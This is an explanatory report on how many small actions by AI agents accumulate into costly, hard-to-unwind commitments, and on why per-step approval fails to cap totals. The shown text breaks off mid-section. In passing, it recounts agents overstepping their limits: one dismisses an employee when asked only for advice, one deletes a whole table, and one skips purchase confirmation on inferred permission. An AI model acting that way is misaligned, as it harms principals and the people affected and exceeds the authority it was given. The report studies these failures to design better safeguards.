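# How Small Actions by AI Agents Add Up to Binding Commitments

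## What it means for an AI agent to commit someone, and what can be undone

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools that change things outside it. While a chatbot produces text for someone to read, an agent can send the email, edit the database, book the room and pay the bill. People and firms now give agents routine errands, which can leave them with a subscription that has eleven months to run, a deposit in a caterer's account, or a customer who expects a refund. Most of the agent's steps are small, and many are easy to reverse on the day it takes them. Together, they can become expensive to undo, even if the agent followed its instructions exactly.

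The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The counterparty is the other party to a contract, payment or promise. When a bakery's agent orders flour, the bakery is the principal and the mill is the counterparty. The agent is neither. Under European law it has no legal personality and is only a technical means of expressing someone's will, as Rida explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (2025), so any duty that arises falls on a person or firm.

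### How one instruction becomes many actions

An agent works in a loop. Its language model reads the instruction, picks a tool and fills in the tool's inputs (a "tool call"). Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to pick the next call. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes this cycle as plan, act, observe and re-plan, and notes that in most current designs the user regains control only when the agent finishes or fails. Coding agents already run this way for minutes to hours.

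In one of the test scenarios that Zhai and colleagues built with simulated tools, a principal makes a single request to plan an event, and the agent takes fifteen steps to carry it out. In the first eight, it searches for venues and caterers, then drafts a plan, a budget and a guest list. Nobody outside sees this work, and no money moves. Each of the other seven steps either reaches other people or moves money. The agent sends out a proposal, then books the venue, orders the catering, sends invitations and a reminder, and pays a deposit and later the final bill.

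### Four kinds of commitment

A commitment is a change that a principal cannot undo without some loss. It may be a debt or duty to others, an asset that has passed to someone else, or data that no longer exists. All three occur in everyday office work.

An agent can commit a firm to a contract while doing a routine task. If a firm asks its agent to keep its software licences current, and the agent accepts a twelve-month renewal on the vendor's website, the firm owes a year of fees even if nobody uses the software. An agent can also transfer assets, for example by paying a deposit to a venue. Getting the money back then depends on the venue's terms and goodwill.

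Deletion differs from the other cases because there may be no counterparty. If someone asks an agent to free up storage and it deletes a folder of old invoices, the principal owes nobody anything as a result but can no longer choose to keep the invoices. Losing that choice is enough to make the deletion a commitment in the sense used here.

Promises are the easiest commitments to overlook. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the shop's support agent replies that the shop will refund the delivery charge. No money has moved and nobody has signed anything, but the customer now counts on the refund. The shop can still break the promise, but doing so will anger the customer and may lead to a legal claim.

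*Always-On Agents* (2026) by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveys agents that keep information from one task to the next. It draws a related distinction between records inside the agent and effects outside it. A well-built agent keeps a ledger of tasks in progress, deadlines and the obligations that follow from them. Its outside effects include payments issued, messages sent and files deleted, which it often cannot literally undo because it does not own the things it has changed. The ledger may not match what has happened outside, so the agent may carry on with a task that the user has already cancelled, or treat a finished purchase as still open. The rest of this report depends on the idea of the aggregate position, meaning all of a principal's outstanding commitments taken together. These commitments exist whether or not the agent has recorded them correctly, so even a good ledger is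 only a copy of the aggregate position.

### Four classes of action, by what it takes to undo them

How hard a commitment is to escape depends first on the action that created it. Zhai and colleagues sort every action an agent can take into four classes, starting with the distinction between the agent's own working record and the state of the world. The record is only data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point, but doing so doesn't remove emails from other people's inboxes.

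Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't necessarily reverse what it did in outside systems, and confusing the two can do damage. Ding and colleagues describe how a restored agent may word a request slightly differently the second time, so that the outside system takes it for a new request and repeats an irreversible step such as a payment. Of the 435 works in their survey, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. They call their collection a scoped map rather than a census, so the figure is rough, but it suggests researchers have given much more attention to what agents can remember than to what they can take back.

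The table gives the classes in plain words, with the general examples that Zhai and colleagues use and the steps of their event-planning task.

| Class | Test | General examples | Planning an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Everything outside the agent stays as it was | Reading a file, querying a database, fetching a web page | Searching for venues and caterers |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it; setting a flag, then unsetting it | Drafting the plan, the budget and the guest list |
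| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending a correction after an email; cancelling a ticket for a fee | Sending the proposal, invitations and reminder; booking the venue; ordering the catering |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment; unique data deleted without a backup | Paying the deposit and the final bill |

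Formally, an action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. Here exec(*a*) is the effect that carrying out *a* has on the state of the world, the circle means "after", and id is the operation that changes nothing. In other words, carrying out the action and then its inverse leaves the world exactly as it was. Zhai and colleagues treat the time and computing spent along the way as sunk, so these do not count.

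A compensable action has no such inverse, but it does have a compensating action, comp(*a*), which leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the principal's new wishes. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s, where engineers broke long transactions into steps and gave each step a repair action in case a later step failed.

Zhai and colleagues define the class at the top of the table in two ways that don't quite match. They call it "idempotent" and give the formula exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), which means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. They also say that the action does not modify the world at all. Switching a flag on satisfies the formula but fails this verbal condition, because it changes something. The verbal condition determines which actions belong in the class, and the table uses it.

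Two of the definitions also require judgement. "Acceptable" depends on what the principal now wants. A follow-up email can correct a wrong start time, but it does little after a confidential salary list has gone to the whole company. "Prohibitive" depends on who is paying, since a cancellation fee of 3,000 dollars is an ordinary expense for a large firm but may be unaffordable for a household. Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to prove that no improvement in planning can remove the cost of undoing a compensable step, though the proof takes the class of each action as given.

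How fully an action can be undone depends on circumstances, and this can change after the agent has acted. A deleted file can be restored exactly while a copy exists somewhere. If the backup system keeps copies for thirty days, the deletion becomes irreversible on the thirty-first, even though the agent has done nothing more. Similarly, deleting a newly created file fully undoes its creation only until a colleague has opened it and acted on its contents.

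Payments also vary in whether they can be undone. Zhai and colleagues class a settled payment as irreversible, which is fair for many transfers but too strict for some card purchases, where the buyer can dispute a charge for defective goods. Settlement may also come later than approval. Amazon's cloud business now sells a checkout service for shopping agents that lets merchants either charge at once or capture the money later, according to The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments*. Until the capture, the payment has not settled and should not be labelled irreversible. The simulated event planner's fixed label for each tool is therefore a simplification, because how committed someone is depends on what can be undone at that moment.

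### What agents can buy, sign and delete in late 2026

Rida sorts delegation into four levels. At the first, the agent fills the cart or writes the draft, and a person explicitly approves it. At the second, the agent handles routine, low-stakes tasks alone, such as renewing a subscription within a spending cap. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs under a mandate that outsiders can verify. At the fourth, it carries out a whole chain of tasks, from comparing offers to booking, paying and forwarding the invoice.

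The shopping products of autumn 2026 handle many of the steps in that chain, but they mostly stay at the lowest level for the payment itself. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a way for agents to pay by card without access to the card details, with a security check for every purchase. It went first to Pro subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and each approval leaves a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

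Other checkouts also require the buyer's approval. Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, lets a browser agent change a shopper's checkout and place the order once the shopper has confirmed it, according to Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026). The Indian payments firm Cashfree opened its checkout to agents in November and also leaves final approval to the customer, according to Business Standard's *Cashfree makes its checkout readable for AI agents to speed up payments*. Amazon's service requires the buyer to approve the exact items and total of every charge, and keeps a signed record that the agent cannot alter.

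OpenAI foresees users approving purchases in advance, within a spending limit, a category of goods or a period of time. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, June 2026) describes a plan under which coding agents could eventually buy computing capacity and other services on their own, within limits the user sets. Mastercard has announced agents that procure services for businesses, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy what it needs from web and advertising providers for a launch campaign. One authorisation would then cover purchases from several sellers. Visa expects that a human will still approve most transactions at first.

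Actual use seems to lag well behind. Meta's agent Muse has more than 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents, and Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Delta and United Airlines ban all agent purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

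For contracts, the most visible supplier is the electronic-signature company Docusign. In early September, Docusign (2026) announced that from the end of that month every AI agent could use its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. According to Exame's *Quando vence o contrato?* (2026), Docusign's own agents review contracts and route supplier renewals in several steps, and the company says human approvals and audit records stay in place. In Japan, where the server was due before the end of 2026, ASCII.jp's *契約管理プラットフォーマーとして“第2フェーズ”を加速させるドキュサイン レビューAIやAIエージェントを投入* (2026) described how a user could ask an everyday AI tool to extend a contract's term and email it to the business partner. Sellers who use Salesforce's agent product can also generate and send contracts from inside it. In these examples, agents prepare, route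 and send contracts but do not sign them unsupervised, although a renewal is no longer a draft once the other side has received it.

An agent needs no new product to delete data, because write access to a file system or database usually includes the ability to delete from it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes agents that edit records and modify infrastructure as well as execute transactions. A bank, a card network and a merchant can each add a check to a card payment, but a delete command often runs entirely on the principal's own systems, where the only safeguards are the ones the principal has set up.

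### Faithful agents, mistaken agents and agents that exceed their instructions

Accounts of agents that cause someone to lose money or data tend to mix three different situations. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian illustrate two of them with cases from a catalogue of twenty-six failure modes by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that probes systems for weaknesses. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a particular record, and the agent misunderstands and deletes the entire database table. In the other, a manager asks a human-resources agent for advice on an underperforming employee. The request is clear enough, but the agent goes beyond it and dismisses the employee.

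Failure statistics often count errors and unauthorised commitments together. In a test with emulated tools that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite, the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time. Failures across the test ranged from invented inputs to binding commitments that nobody had authorised.

A faithful agent stays within its instructions and permissions as its principal meant them. Suppose the event planner reads the request correctly, picks a good venue at a fair price and gets the office manager's approval before every booking and payment. Then, three weeks before the date, the company cancels the event. The company now has to get out of the venue contract, cancel the catering order, try to recover the deposit and write to the guests. An investigator reading the log would find no step where the agent should have acted differently.

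The usual safeguards would not have made the event planner pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should pause when an input is missing, when it cannot confirm the state of things, or when an action would create a binding commitment without explicit approval. These rules are sensible protection against mistakes and overreach, but the event planner had its inputs, confirmations and approvals.

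The boundary can blur over time. Ding and colleagues describe a user whose preference for fast checkout builds up over many exchanges until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. Each exchange looks harmless, but the user never agreed to skip confirmation. By the definition above, an agent that does so has exceeded its instructions, even if the change was gradual.

What follows is mainly about agents that faithfully carry out their instructions. It also uses cases where agents err or exceed their instructions to explain recovery, since restoring a deleted table takes the same work whether the agent misread the request or followed it exactly.

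## How reversible steps add up to a position that is costly to unwind

The company that cancels its event three weeks before the date has to leave several commitments at once: a venue, a caterer, a deposit and guests who have made plans. Adding up the cost of leaving each one separately can give about the right total, but it can also give one that is far too low or, for some combinations, too high. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the commitments change over time and how they affect each other.

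### The unwind cost of a set of actions

Let *S* be a set of actions that an agent has taken. Its unwind cost at time *t*, Uₜ(*S*), is the least that the principal must give up from *t* onwards to be free of every commitment those actions created. It covers cancellation fees, payments the principal cannot escape, repair work, and the value of anything lost for good. For a single action *a*, uₜ(*a*) is what the unwind cost would be at time *t* if the agent had taken only that action, and u₀(*a*) is the same cost on the day the agent acted.

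Anyone who looks at each action as it happens sees only the u₀ figures. The position is worse than it looked if Uₜ(*S*) is greater than Σ u₀(*a*), where Σ means the sum over all the actions in *S*. The gap has two parts:

Uₜ(*S*) − Σ u₀(*a*) = Σ [uₜ(*a*) − u₀(*a*)] + [Uₜ(*S*) − Σ uₜ(*a*)]

The term Σ [uₜ(*a*) − u₀(*a*)] is ageing, the total increase in the cost of undoing each action separately since the agent acted. The term [Uₜ(*S*) − Σ uₜ(*a*)] is interaction, which can be negative. It is the cost of undoing the actions together minus the total cost of undoing them separately on the same day.

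Zhai and colleagues leave out both terms. They define the cost of changing a plan as the cost of the repair actions plus the discarded work, and they assume that costs simply add up. Each tool in their tests also has a fixed class, so the cost of backing out never rises over time. This simplification is reasonable for a fifteen-step task that takes minutes, but less so for an agent that has been buying, promising and deleting for months.

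Even a single action can have more than one possible cost of reversal. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) calculate these costs for actions whose outcomes are uncertain. In their shopping example, every step costs one unit except a return, which costs ten. To reverse an order, the agent must get back to having the item in its cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches again and adds the item, for a total of 3 units. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item before searching and adding it again, which brings the total to 12. In both cases, the worst-case cost has no upper limit, because the item may sell out any number of times before the agent can add it, and each time the agent must search again.

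Canonaco and colleagues tried their method on 1,871 actions from twenty planning puzzles. It certified a guaranteed recovery with a cost ceiling for 383 actions and without one for 506, although 504 of those 506 come from a single puzzle. The puzzles are standard test problems, such as stacking blocks and running lifts, so the proportions are weak evidence about purchases. The distinction between recovery with and without a ceiling is still useful, because Uₜ(*S*) as defined here covers only the cheapest exit that works, and a cautious principal would set aside more.

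### Exit windows lapse

Suppose an agent signs one software contract every working day, as its principal asked. Each contract costs $1,000 a month for twelve months. The principal can cancel it free of charge for 14 days and has no way out afterwards. (Actual cancellation rights differ by country and type of buyer.)

The number of contracts that the principal can still cancel equals the signing rate multiplied by the length of the cancellation window. The agent signs five contracts a week and the window lasts two weeks, so ten contracts are still cancellable at any time. The same rule, known in queueing theory as Little's law, also gives the number of contracts in force. Each contract lasts 52 weeks, so that number levels off at about 260.

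After 100 working days, or 140 calendar days, 90 contracts have passed their exit dates. Their ages are spread evenly from 14 to 140 days and average 77. Each contract costs $12,000 a year, so the principal has paid about $2,530 on the average contract and still owes about $9,470, or roughly $852,000 across all 90. After a full year, just over 250 contracts are past their exit dates, with about 175 days left to run on average. The principal then owes an average of about $5,770 per contract, or about $1.45 million in all.

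| Time since the first contract | In force | Free to cancel | Locked | Owed on locked contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 10 | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 50 working days | 50 | 10 | 40 | $425,000 |
| 100 working days | 100 | 10 | 90 | $852,000 |
| 200 working days | 200 | 10 | 190 | $1,362,000 |
| One year | about 260 | 10 | about 250 | $1,447,000 |
| Two years, without renewals | about 260 | 10 | about 250 | $1,447,000 |

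These figures are based on continuous payment. Monthly bills would raise the 100-day figure by about $45,000 if the principal pays at the end of each month and lower it by about as much if the principal pays at the start. The principal gets the software in return for the debt, so the debt is a loss only to the extent that the principal no longer wants the software. An unwind cost applies to that situation.

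The entire $852,000 comes from the contracts ageing, because each one was free to cancel on the day the agent signed it, so Σ u₀(*a*) is zero, and the contracts don't affect one another. From the second week on, someone who checked the account every Friday would find ten contracts that were free to cancel each time.

Once the position has levelled off, the debt equals *p* × *r* × (*T* − *w*)² / 2, where *p* is the price per day, *r* the number of contracts signed per day, *T* the length of a contract and *w* the exit window, both in days. Contract length is therefore more worth bargaining over than the exit window. Doubling the exit window to 28 days lowers the debt only from $1.45 million to $1.33 million, while halving the contract length to six months lowers it to about $333,000. The debt is proportional to the signing rate, so a person who signed one such contract a month would have the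 same share locked in but a far smaller debt.

The same rule applies to any action that can be undone only until a deadline. If backups are kept for thirty days and an agent deletes twenty files a day, only the latest 600 can be recovered. Similarly, an order that costs 3 units to reverse on Monday may cost 12 on Wednesday, once it has shipped.

### The last copy goes

A firm keeps its old invoices on a laptop, an office server and a backup disk. Deleting one copy is reversible, because someone can copy the files back for a small cost *c*. Deleting two is also reversible, for 2*c*. If all three are deleted, the firm has to recreate the invoices at a cost *V*, and if nobody can recreate them, the deletions are permanent. Reversing each deletion separately would cost 3*c* in total, so the other *V* − 3*c*, which may be nearly all of *V*, arises only because all three copies were deleted.

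The last deletion looks the same as the other two and may even use the same command. An agent could carry out all three under sensible instructions, clearing old files off the laptop in March, retiring the server in June and wiping the disk for reuse in September.

One safeguard is to let the agent delete a copy only if another one exists. This works if the deletions run one after another and each check reads the current state of the archive, but it can fail if the checks overlap. Database engineers call this failure write skew, and *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates it with a rota of doctors. Alice and Bob are on call, and at least one doctor must stay on. Two transactions start at the same moment, and each finds two doctors on call. One takes Alice off and the other takes Bob off, which leaves nobody. If they had run in turn, the second would have found only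 one doctor on call and stopped.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* describes the general case, in which two transactions read the same two records, whose values together satisfy a rule, and can then break the rule by each changing a different one. Locking the records that change doesn't prevent this, because the transactions change different records. With three agents and three copies, each agent finds the other two copies in place and deletes its own, so none remain.

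Agents leave more room for such overlaps than ordinary database programs do. An agent may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading a value and acting on it, and nothing locks the value in the meantime (Khan, 2026, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*). In Khan's tests on three shared tasks, agents acted on outdated readings in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions. Khan designed the tasks at the two extremes to produce those results, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the task but don't estimate how common the problem is.

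A single agent can also act on an outdated reading. Whatever a model has read stays in its context unchanged, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoAgent*, so the model keeps treating the value as current until something makes it check again. Suppose an agent lists every copy in the morning and deletes copies in the afternoon. If it approves each deletion because the morning list shows two other copies, it can empty the archive.

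### Leaving moves the price

Selling one used coffee machine has little effect on the price of used coffee machines, but selling a hundred in the same town in the same week has a much larger one. In the simplest model, the price drops by *k* for every unit on sale, so someone who sells *Q* units gets *kQ* less for each and loses *kQ*² in total. If the principal adds up the cost of selling each of a hundred units on its own, the total is 100*k*, but selling them together costs *k* × 100², or 10,000*k*.

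In liquid markets, the cost of a large sale grows more slowly than the square of its size. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analysed the orders of every trading account in the liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They measured how far the price moved when a trader split a large order into many small ones. Across 2,299 stock samples, the movement grew roughly with the square root of order size, with an average exponent of 0.489, or 0.500 after a correction for sample size. The result also held for 1,293 active traders examined individually, although those estimates are noisier. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same pattern for Apple shares, using only the public record of orders.

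If the price falls in proportion to √*Q*, the total loss grows as *Q* × √*Q*, or *Q*^1.5. The loss on a hundred units sold together is then 1,000*k*, which is ten times the sum of the separate losses, rather than the hundred times that *kQ*² gives. For small orders, Sato and Kanazawa expect the price to move in proportion to size, which gives *kQ*² again. So *kQ*² is a fair model of small sales but overstates the loss on large ones that a seller can spread out.

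Selling in a hurry costs more. Scandolo and Acerbi (2011), in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, used one day's order books to calculate the cost of selling a portfolio of 36 American shares all at once. The cost was 0.2 per cent for a $1 million portfolio, 1.74 per cent at $10 million, 11.23 per cent at $100 million and 14.78 per cent at $1 billion. Increasing the portfolio a hundredfold, from $1 million to $100 million, therefore raised the cost about 5,600-fold, from about $2,000 to about $11.2 million. That increase is between the results of the two formulas. Most of the cost at $100 million came from the four shares that were hardest to sell.

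Exits that are free individually can cost money when made together. In an Italian order book that Scandolo and Acerbi reproduce, buyers offer €0.925 a share for the first 3,300 shares, €0.92 for the next 1,000 and €0.90 for the 5,000 after that. Any single lot of 100 shares would sell at the best price, but fifty lots sold together would bring in €4,602.50 instead of €4,625. The €22.50 shortfall is small, but it arises entirely from selling the lots together. Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, make the general point that when assets are hard to sell, the value of a portfolio need not be the sum of the values of its parts.

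Few principals will have an agent that trades millions of shares, but the same thing can happen on a small scale wherever getting out means finding a buyer, as with surplus stock, spare office space or a block of conference tickets. The difficulty depends on the size of the holding relative to the number of buyers. A hundred tickets to a conference with three hundred places are much harder to sell than a hundred shares of Apple.

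### Later steps and other people build on earlier ones

On the day the event-planning agent books a venue, cancelling the booking affects only the venue. A month later, the caterer has planned a delivery to that address and sixty guests have arranged their travel. The later commitments depend partly on the agent's own steps and partly on other people's plans, and these have different effects on how hard the booking is to undo.

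Suppose an agent takes *n* steps, each builds on the one before, and each takes effort *c* to undo. Undoing all of them takes *nc*, the same as if the steps were independent. But the links make it harder to reverse only an early step. A principal that wants to drop just the first step has to undo all *n*, which takes *n* times the effort it would have taken before the agent built on that step.

Zhai and colleagues propose a rollback rule for when the principal changes its mind. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new wishes, then undoes or repairs that action and everything after it. If the venue is the problem, the software also cancels the later catering order, even if the caterer could have served another hall. Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest way to back out under their assumptions, but they compare it only with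 options that keep an unbroken run of early steps and drop the rest.

Unwinding a position more selectively requires a map of which steps depend on which. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method for repairing an agent after it has relied on a false record. The software builds a graph linking each record to the claims, plans and actions that used it, traces everything downstream of the false record, and reruns only the affected steps that lack independent support. This can save a lot of work inside the agent's own files. But it can't undo irreversible effects on the outside world, and rerunning a step that has such effects requires either a system that can be reset or a suitable repair action.

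Databases solve the same problem with a standard method called cascading abort. When one transaction fails, the database also undoes every later one that used its results. Khan built a version for agents that share a memory and tested it with models from three families. In all 120 sessions in which supervising agents withdrew a plan, the software kept other agents from acting on it, while the unprotected version let the error through. Khan notes, however, that the method assumes the system can undo each effect, which it can't do once an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

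When other people rely on a commitment, backing out of it creates costs that don't appear in the list of the agent's actions. Guests may have bought train tickets they cannot return. A customer who was promised delivery by Friday may have turned down another supplier. The law determines whether the principal must pay for such losses, but even a principal with no legal duty may have to pay something to keep the relationship. These costs usually grow with time, because people keep making plans for as long as the commitment appears firm.

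Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later in a task. They write about agents that act on too little information, but a correct action can have the same effect. The venue was the right choice when the planner booked it, but everything that followed still depended on it.

### Nobody holds the complete record

The definition of Uₜ(*S*) assumes that the principal knows what *S* contains. If the principal's list is incomplete, unwinding will take more than Uₜ(*S*), because the principal first has to find its commitments and will probably miss some.

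Software that automates an exit has the same limitation. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through their windows and buttons. When a user asks to go back to an earlier point, TaskVM works out the repair steps using only the actions it has recorded. If the agent also agreed to something in a phone call or in an application outside the system, that agreement stays in force.

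Ding and colleagues describe how an agent that summarises its history can merge many dated, sourced entries into one unsourced statement, dropping the exact date or identifier that a later action will need. For a contract, that might be the cancellation deadline or the order number. They argue that every outside effect should be linked to the records behind it, so that someone who finds a bad record can list the effects it led to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that agents usually proceed without recording their assumptions. As a result, two parties who agree that they have a deal may disagree about its terms.

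Lapsed exit windows cost more when records are missing. In the contract example, the principal might tell the agent to stop signing after 100 working days and try to cancel whatever it can. With a full list, the principal could cancel ten contracts that afternoon. If it needs two weeks to find out which contracts exist, all ten will pass their exit dates, each with about $11,500 still to pay. The delay adds about $115,000 to the $852,000. If the list also leaves out one contract in twenty, the principal will unknowingly keep paying a total of $5,000 a month for five of the hundred contracts.

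### Positions that cancel out

Interaction between positions can also reduce the cost of unwinding them. Suppose an agent has one contract to buy a hundred tonnes of flour for delivery in March and another to sell the same amount of the same flour that month. Leaving either contract on its own would be expensive if the price had moved against it. But the two nearly cancel out, because the principal can pass the flour from its supplier to its customer. In the *kQ*² model, two opposite positions of size *Q* cost 2*kQ*² to leave separately and nothing to leave together.

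The direction of the steps therefore matters as much as their number. Scandolo and Acerbi show that two portfolios bring in no more when sold together than when sold separately, provided neither holds a positive amount of an asset in which the other has a negative amount. Otherwise, the combined portfolio may be worth more than the two separately.

Even a weak correlation between positions can make them much more expensive to leave together than separately. Suppose there are a hundred positions of one unit, each equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. If their directions are independent, the average cost of leaving them all together is 100*k*, the same as leaving each one separately, because the extra cost when purchases or sales predominate balances the savings when they mostly cancel. If the correlation between any two positions is ρ, the average cost is *k*(100 + 9,900ρ). When all of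 them are in the same direction, ρ is 1 and the cost is 10,000*k*. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the average to 1,090*k*, about eleven times the cost of leaving them separately.

Ending many commitments together can also cost less than ending each one separately. If a principal holds forty subscriptions from one vendor, a single negotiation may end them all, and the vendor may accept a modest settlement to keep the customer. Pricing each exit separately would count the hours spent on that negotiation forty times.

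But offsetting works only under narrow conditions. The flour must be of the same kind and arrive on time, and both the mill and the customer must keep their word. If the customer goes bankrupt in February, the principal still has the purchase but no sale to offset it. Deletions do not offset each other, and neither do promises to different people. Routine errands also tend to run in one direction. A purchasing agent mostly buys and a clean-up agent mostly deletes, so their positions will often add up where a trader's might cancel out.

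### What takes several agents and what takes one

A single agent can let contracts pass their exit dates, sell enough to depress a price, make a promise that other people come to rely on, or leave a deadline out of a summary. For contracts and prices, the effect depends on the total signed or sold, however many agents are involved. Ten agents that each sign one contract a day leave the principal in the same position as one agent that signs ten a day.

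A single agent can also delete the last copy, whether by following separate instructions over several months or by working from an old list. But it takes at least two agents to produce a failure in which each has an accurate view when it looks and the harm comes from how their steps interleave. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software. A second had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, matching its current version. The first agent made its list before the trial copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair. Both finished and reported success, but the cluster was left with a trial copy of the faulty version, which would have raised no alarm until it began to receive customers' traffic.

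If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial copy would have ended up on the good version. Lyu and colleagues chose ten tasks because the agents' work would collide, and agents without coordination passed only 13 per cent of trials on them.

Using several agents can also make the principal's positions more alike. If purchasing agents all watch the same price alert, they may all buy on the same morning, whereas agents acting on different information will sometimes buy and sometimes hold back. In the simulated fleet that Mohammadi (2026) describes in *The Irreversibility Budget*, checking each purchase separately was enough to keep ten such agents within the principal's loss limit, but not fifty.

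## Why approving each step does not approve the total

Suppose a principal lets its agent spend up to $500 on any one purchase but wants to spend no more than $5,000 in all. Eleven purchases of $490 would each pass the check, but together they cost $5,390. In general, a limit of ℓ per step keeps the total of *n* steps to at most *n*ℓ, so it caps the total only if something else caps the number of steps.

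*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in general terms. Most agents today work under per-step approval, where a guard looks at each tool call alone, but the principal also has a wider policy for the task as a whole. A "compositional authorization failure" occurs when every action passes its own check but the actions together break the wider policy. The paper also contains an impossibility theorem, but it concerns a different kind of policy and does not rule out a checker that can control a total.

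### Policies on one run and policies that compare runs

A run is the full sequence of actions an agent takes. Anyone with the complete record of a run can tell whether the agent complied with a policy such as "Spend no more than $5,000." Checking other policies requires comparing the run with a second one, usually one that shows how the agent behaves when some fact is different.

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the comparative kind with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when she is free or busy. Its proposals are allowed to depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why a slot is busy. In one version of her week, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are for free slots, and neither message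 contains anything improper. But the weeks differ only in why that slot is busy, so the reason must have affected the offer, which nobody could tell from one run alone.

Formally, the policy requires that for any two runs *t* and *t*′:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

Here, low is the request and its declared purpose, hi is the sensitive context the agent can read, and D selects the part of that context the agent may use for that purpose. obs is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the details relevant to the policy. Two runs with the same request and the same permitted information must disclose the same things.

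The proof of the impossibility theorem considers the case where *t* and *t*′ are the same run. The condition then holds because everything equals itself, so every run complies when judged alone. A checker that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any of them, so it misses every violation. A more sophisticated checker or a more detailed log would not help. The remaining options are to accept some false alarms, compare runs (live or in a later audit), or give the assistant only the free and busy times.

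Pandey and colleagues also gave versions of the calendar case to nine language models acting as guards. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three trials, but also blocked one in a harmless control. When each model saw both runs together, eight caught the problem in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

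### A cap on a total needs a memory

If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an action and *L* is the cap, the policy on a total is:

*c*(*a*₁) + *c*(*a*₂) + … + *c*(*a*ₙ) ≤ *L*

In any run that breaks this policy, one action first pushes the sum above *L*. A checker that keeps a running total can refuse that action. Pandey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for cumulative consent, which limits how much an agent may disclose over a whole run. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties because every violation can be detected from a finite initial part of a single run.

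A cap that covers many tasks is still not a comparative policy, because a checker can apply it by adding up a single history. A firm's spending over a year may come from hundreds of errands and several agents, but the checker can total it if its memory covers all of them (a later section deals with shared ledgers). Compliance with a comparative policy depends on what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. For example, a shop has a comparative policy if it wants its support agent to promise refunds regardless of a customer's nationality. If the shop also caps total refunds at $2,000 a month, the checker only has to add up the refunds to apply that cap.

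The checker must also know what an action will cost before the agent takes it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up an agent's use of computing resources after each action and halts the agent at a threshold. Since the total resources used by a call to a language model are known only when the call ends, the monitor can block later calls but not the call that exceeds the threshold. Shops state their prices in advance, so this problem mainly affects metered services.

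A checker can block a signature, but it can't stop a contract's exit window from closing later, as happened with 90 of the software contracts. It therefore has to count each contract at its locked-in price from the day of signing. At $12,000 a contract, a $600,000 cap would let the agent sign fifty, and the checker would block the next one about ten weeks after the agent started.

Few existing systems keep this kind of memory. Pandey and colleagues compared the published designs of six protection mechanisms, without running them, and found that only Fides and SAFEFLOW had what they needed to enforce cumulative consent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named enforcement while the agent runs and limits on aggregation as the two main unresolved gaps. They treat aggregation mainly as a question of information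 flow, so their finding is only indirect evidence about money.

### One live agent under three guards

Pandey and colleagues tested cumulative consent with a working agent built on Qwen3-30B, a model anyone can download. The agent handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but several together could exceed what the user had agreed to share. They ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions.

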